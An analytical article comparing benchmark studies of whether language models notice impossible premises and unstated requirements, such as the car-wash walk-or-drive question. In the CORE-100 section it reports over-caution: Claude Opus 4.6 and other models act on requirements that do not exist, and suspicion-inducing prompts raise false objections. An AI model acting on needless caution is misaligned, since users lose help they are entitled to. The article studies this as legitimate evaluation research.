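One question about a car wash can't show how common such failures are. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests for help with something impossible. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with game tokens from an amusement park and asks how much change to expect. The requests contain six irrelevant numbers on average, which can lead the model to start calculating.

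A model avoids the trap if it points out the impossibility and declines to do the task. Another model graded the answers. The table shows results for six of the 12 models tested.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Did the task without noticing the problem | Noticed the problem but did the task anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 41.1% | 13.2% |
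| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 33.2% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, and eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30% of the traps. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These rates don't show how often assistants fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are, and they chose the requests for their difficulty. They tried each draft on one of four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-R1. A draft could go into the benchmark if the model failed and the request sounded natural enough. If the model spotted the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. Wu and colleagues also give no scores for people, some of whom might work out the cost of carrying the sand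 without thinking about the hole in the funnel.

### Which failures the researchers tested again

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or held it and failed to use it. They took failures from four models and put the problem to the same model again in three ways:

- **A hint.** A note before the original request said that it might contain an impossible premise, and told the model to say first whether the premise was realistic.
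- **A warning.** The note said that the request was a trap with an impossible premise, and asked the model to identify and explain it.
- **A direct question.** The researchers removed the request altogether. They gave the model one sentence about the physical fact behind the trap and asked whether it was realistic and why.

The table shows how often the model now gave a fully correct answer.

| Second attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
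|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Warning | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Direct question | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the misleading request suppresses knowledge the models have. But they retested only the failures in the last column of the earlier table, where the model had noticed the problem and done the task anyway. A model that says sand will run out of a funnel has already shown that it knows this. The high recovery rates confirm that knowledge, but they are not evidence about the cases in which the model never mentioned the problem.

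Those untested cases make up most of the failures for two of the models. By the published rates, the retest covered about 60% of GLM-5.1's failures and 56% of Kimi-K2's, but only 24% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 21% of DeepSeek-R1's. These shares are approximate, because another figure in the paper implies more cases of late noticing than would be possible under the published rates. Asking the models the direct question for the remaining failures would have been a much better test of whether knowledge was missing.

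Another experiment in the same paper covers those failures. Wu and colleagues reran the whole benchmark on two models with an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible. The share of tasks done with no sign of noticing the problem fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instruction didn't mention funnels or game tokens, so the specific objections must have come from the models.

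That is better evidence that the models held most of the relevant facts, but it is also incomplete, because every request in SaliTrap is impossible and a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Adding matching requests that are possible, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, would control for this.

### Removing the reason for the right answer

Li and colleagues built their tests around that control. They point out that "drive" is the right answer to the car wash question, but also the answer of a model that always prefers driving. To tell the two apart, they compare pairs of questions. In the "active" version an unstated requirement applies, and in the "removed" version it doesn't. For example:

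- **Active:** The user wants to get a car washed at a nearby car wash. The car has to be there, so the user should drive.
- **Removed:** The user wants to buy a gift card at the same car wash. The car can stay at home, so the user should walk.

A model that takes the requirement into account should change its answer. Li and colleagues measure this with a score called selectivity:

S = P(C | active) − P(C | removed)

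Here C is the action the requirement calls for, which in this pair is driving. If a model recommends driving in seven of seven attempts at the active version and two of seven at the removed version, its selectivity is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always recommends walking has a selectivity of 0 − 0 = 0. But their accuracy on the active version alone would be 100% and 0%, respectively.

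Their main benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ by only one or a few words. In one pair, "couch" is replaced with "lamp", so the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action for each version and that action differed between the two.

The table gives results for five of the ten models tested. The last column covers only the active versions of 16 scenarios where, as in the car wash question, an object has to be at the destination.

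| | Chose C, active version | Chose C, removed version | Selectivity | Chose C on questions like the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | not reported |

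The human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the pairs. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the humans, by a trivial margin.

All ten models acted on a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a requirement but in 19 of the 100 pairs usually chose the more cautious action in both versions. Some of its correct answers in the active versions may therefore reflect a general preference for the cautious option. It ranks first of the ten models on the active versions alone, but fourth on selectivity.

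Choosing the cautious action in the removed version, such as driving 50 metres to buy a gift card, does not always reflect an error about the world. About one in ten human ratings also favoured the more cautious action when it wasn't needed. Low selectivity shows that a model's advice doesn't depend much on the requirement, but the model may still encode the fact behind the requirement.

Models missed requirements mainly on questions like the car wash one. On average, the ten models chose the right action 73% of the time on these questions and at least 92% of the time on every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

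Li and colleagues also tried stating the requirement in the prompt, for example by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the active versions from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's fabric made almost no difference. The model could use the requirement when it was given but had trouble coming up with it unaided, which could mean that it failed to recall a fact or that it didn't hold the fact at all.

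### How distance competes with the need for a car

To see how a requirement affects a decision, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They tested seven models with publicly available parameters and measured how strongly each favoured walking:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is positive if the model favours walking and negative if it favours driving. For comparison, the same models were asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense for short distances and driving for long ones.

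In all seven models, the car wash score fell gradually as the distance grew, much as the coffee shop score did, but from a lower starting point. If the need to bring the car governed the decision, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, which correspond to odds in favour of walking of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1. The car wash prompt raised the odds of driving more than 30-fold, but the model didn't switch to driving until the car wash was 2 kilometres away.

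GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that gave the right answer at short distances, and it did so because its preference for walking was weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, so a modest shift towards driving made the car wash score negative. Li and colleagues conclude that the requirement influences the decision but does not determine it.

Even that may overstate what the models encode. The coffee shop prompts don't mention a car, and the word "car" alone could make "drive" more likely, whatever the model encodes about car washes. In a separate test, the researchers kept the car wash in the prompt but hid or replaced the goal of getting the car washed. If the models favoured driving because the car was needed, this should have pushed every model towards walking. The effects were mostly small, and some were towards driving. A version of the distance test with gift cards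 in place of coffee would help to separate the effect of the word "car" from the effect of encoding that the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

The distance test also measured the models' choice before they could write any reasoning. A model that prefers walking by 130 to 1 at that point may still reach the right answer if it reasons first, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did when it had to name the task.

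### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' results are compatible, since both could easily be true of the same model. Wu and colleagues found that models can often state a fact they have just failed to act on, and Li and colleagues found that models' decisions depend too little on such facts. Li and colleagues also say that their claims are about behaviour, so they take no position on whether the models hold the facts.

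The studies disagree about what a successful prompt shows. Wu and colleagues found that a model improves when told to check for impossible premises, and they take this as evidence that it already had the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, including one that asked for a list of the conditions needed to achieve the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly raised selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions barely changed its accuracy on the active versions but made it act on absent requirements about 5 points more often.

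A fourth prompt asked the models to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable. For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the rate of acting on absent requirements by 31 points, with almost no effect on the active versions. Such prompts can make a model more likely to flag problems without making it better at recognising real ones, and SaliTrap can't distinguish the two effects.

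Suspicion probably explains only part of the gains on SaliTrap, because the models had much more room to improve there. GLM-5.1 initially avoided only about a quarter of the traps, while most models were already close to perfect on the active versions in CORE-100. A fully correct answer in Wu and colleagues' retest also had to explain the problem, which is harder than choosing between two options.

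Combining the designs would settle most of this. For each failure in which a model never mentioned the problem, a researcher could ask the model directly whether a worker can carry loose sand in an open funnel, and then whether a worker can carry it in a bucket. If the model answers no to the first question and yes to the second, it encodes the fact and can state it, but originally failed to apply it. Answering no to both would show only caution. The person or model grading the answers shouldn't be told which problem the original request contained. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model that information, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong.

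### How large the problem is

SaliTrap and the car wash question both drew attention because models failed them, which makes it easy to overestimate how often assistants get everyday matters wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November 2026, gives a broader picture, with 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four similar questions. It also favors questions that models sometimes fail, because a starting question was kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

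The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. The main score is much stricter, because a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in all. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. A model that made errors at random 3% of the time would pass only about 61% of the families, so the top models' errors must cluster in particular kinds of question.

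Most of these failures involve images. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% from miscounting objects. Prompts with images make up 58% of the benchmark, so visual errors are more common than the mix of questions would suggest. These errors don't show that a model lacks commonsense knowledge, since miscounting coffee mugs in a photograph isn't caused by missing a fact about mugs.

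The benchmark is much less informative about commonsense knowledge itself. Only four of the 136 families are classed as commonsense and physical reasoning, so a model could fail all four and still score 97%.

SimpleBench is closer to the car wash question. It has more than 200 multiple-choice text questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Early models did far worse (OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%), but by November 2025 the best score was 76.4%, from Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's website has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives a score of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

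The best models are now about level with that human baseline. The baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so chance alone could move their average by about 5 points in either direction. SimpleBench also helps models by using a prompt that, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, aims to get the best performance out of them. Someone asking about a car wash gives no sign that the question needs care, so a model could match people on SimpleBench and still recommend walking.

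### The newest models and the car wash

By July 2026, when Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 results, some models had largely stopped making this mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time on the 16 scenarios like the car wash, while GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time. All three are large commercial models released within a few months of one another, so this wide gap probably has more to do with how their developers trained them to answer than with what they know about cars. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the test, and their high scores on Humanity's First Exam don't establish how they would do on CORE-100.

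The original question would no longer be a good test of newer models, because people have discussed it online since February 2026 and the models may have learned the answer from their training text. Li and colleagues warn that this could already have raised some of the scores they report for active versions, though comparing pairs of questions partly corrects for it. A new pair would be more useful, such as whether to walk or drive to a garage 50 metres away to have a car's brakes checked, and whether to walk or drive there to pay for last week's repair.
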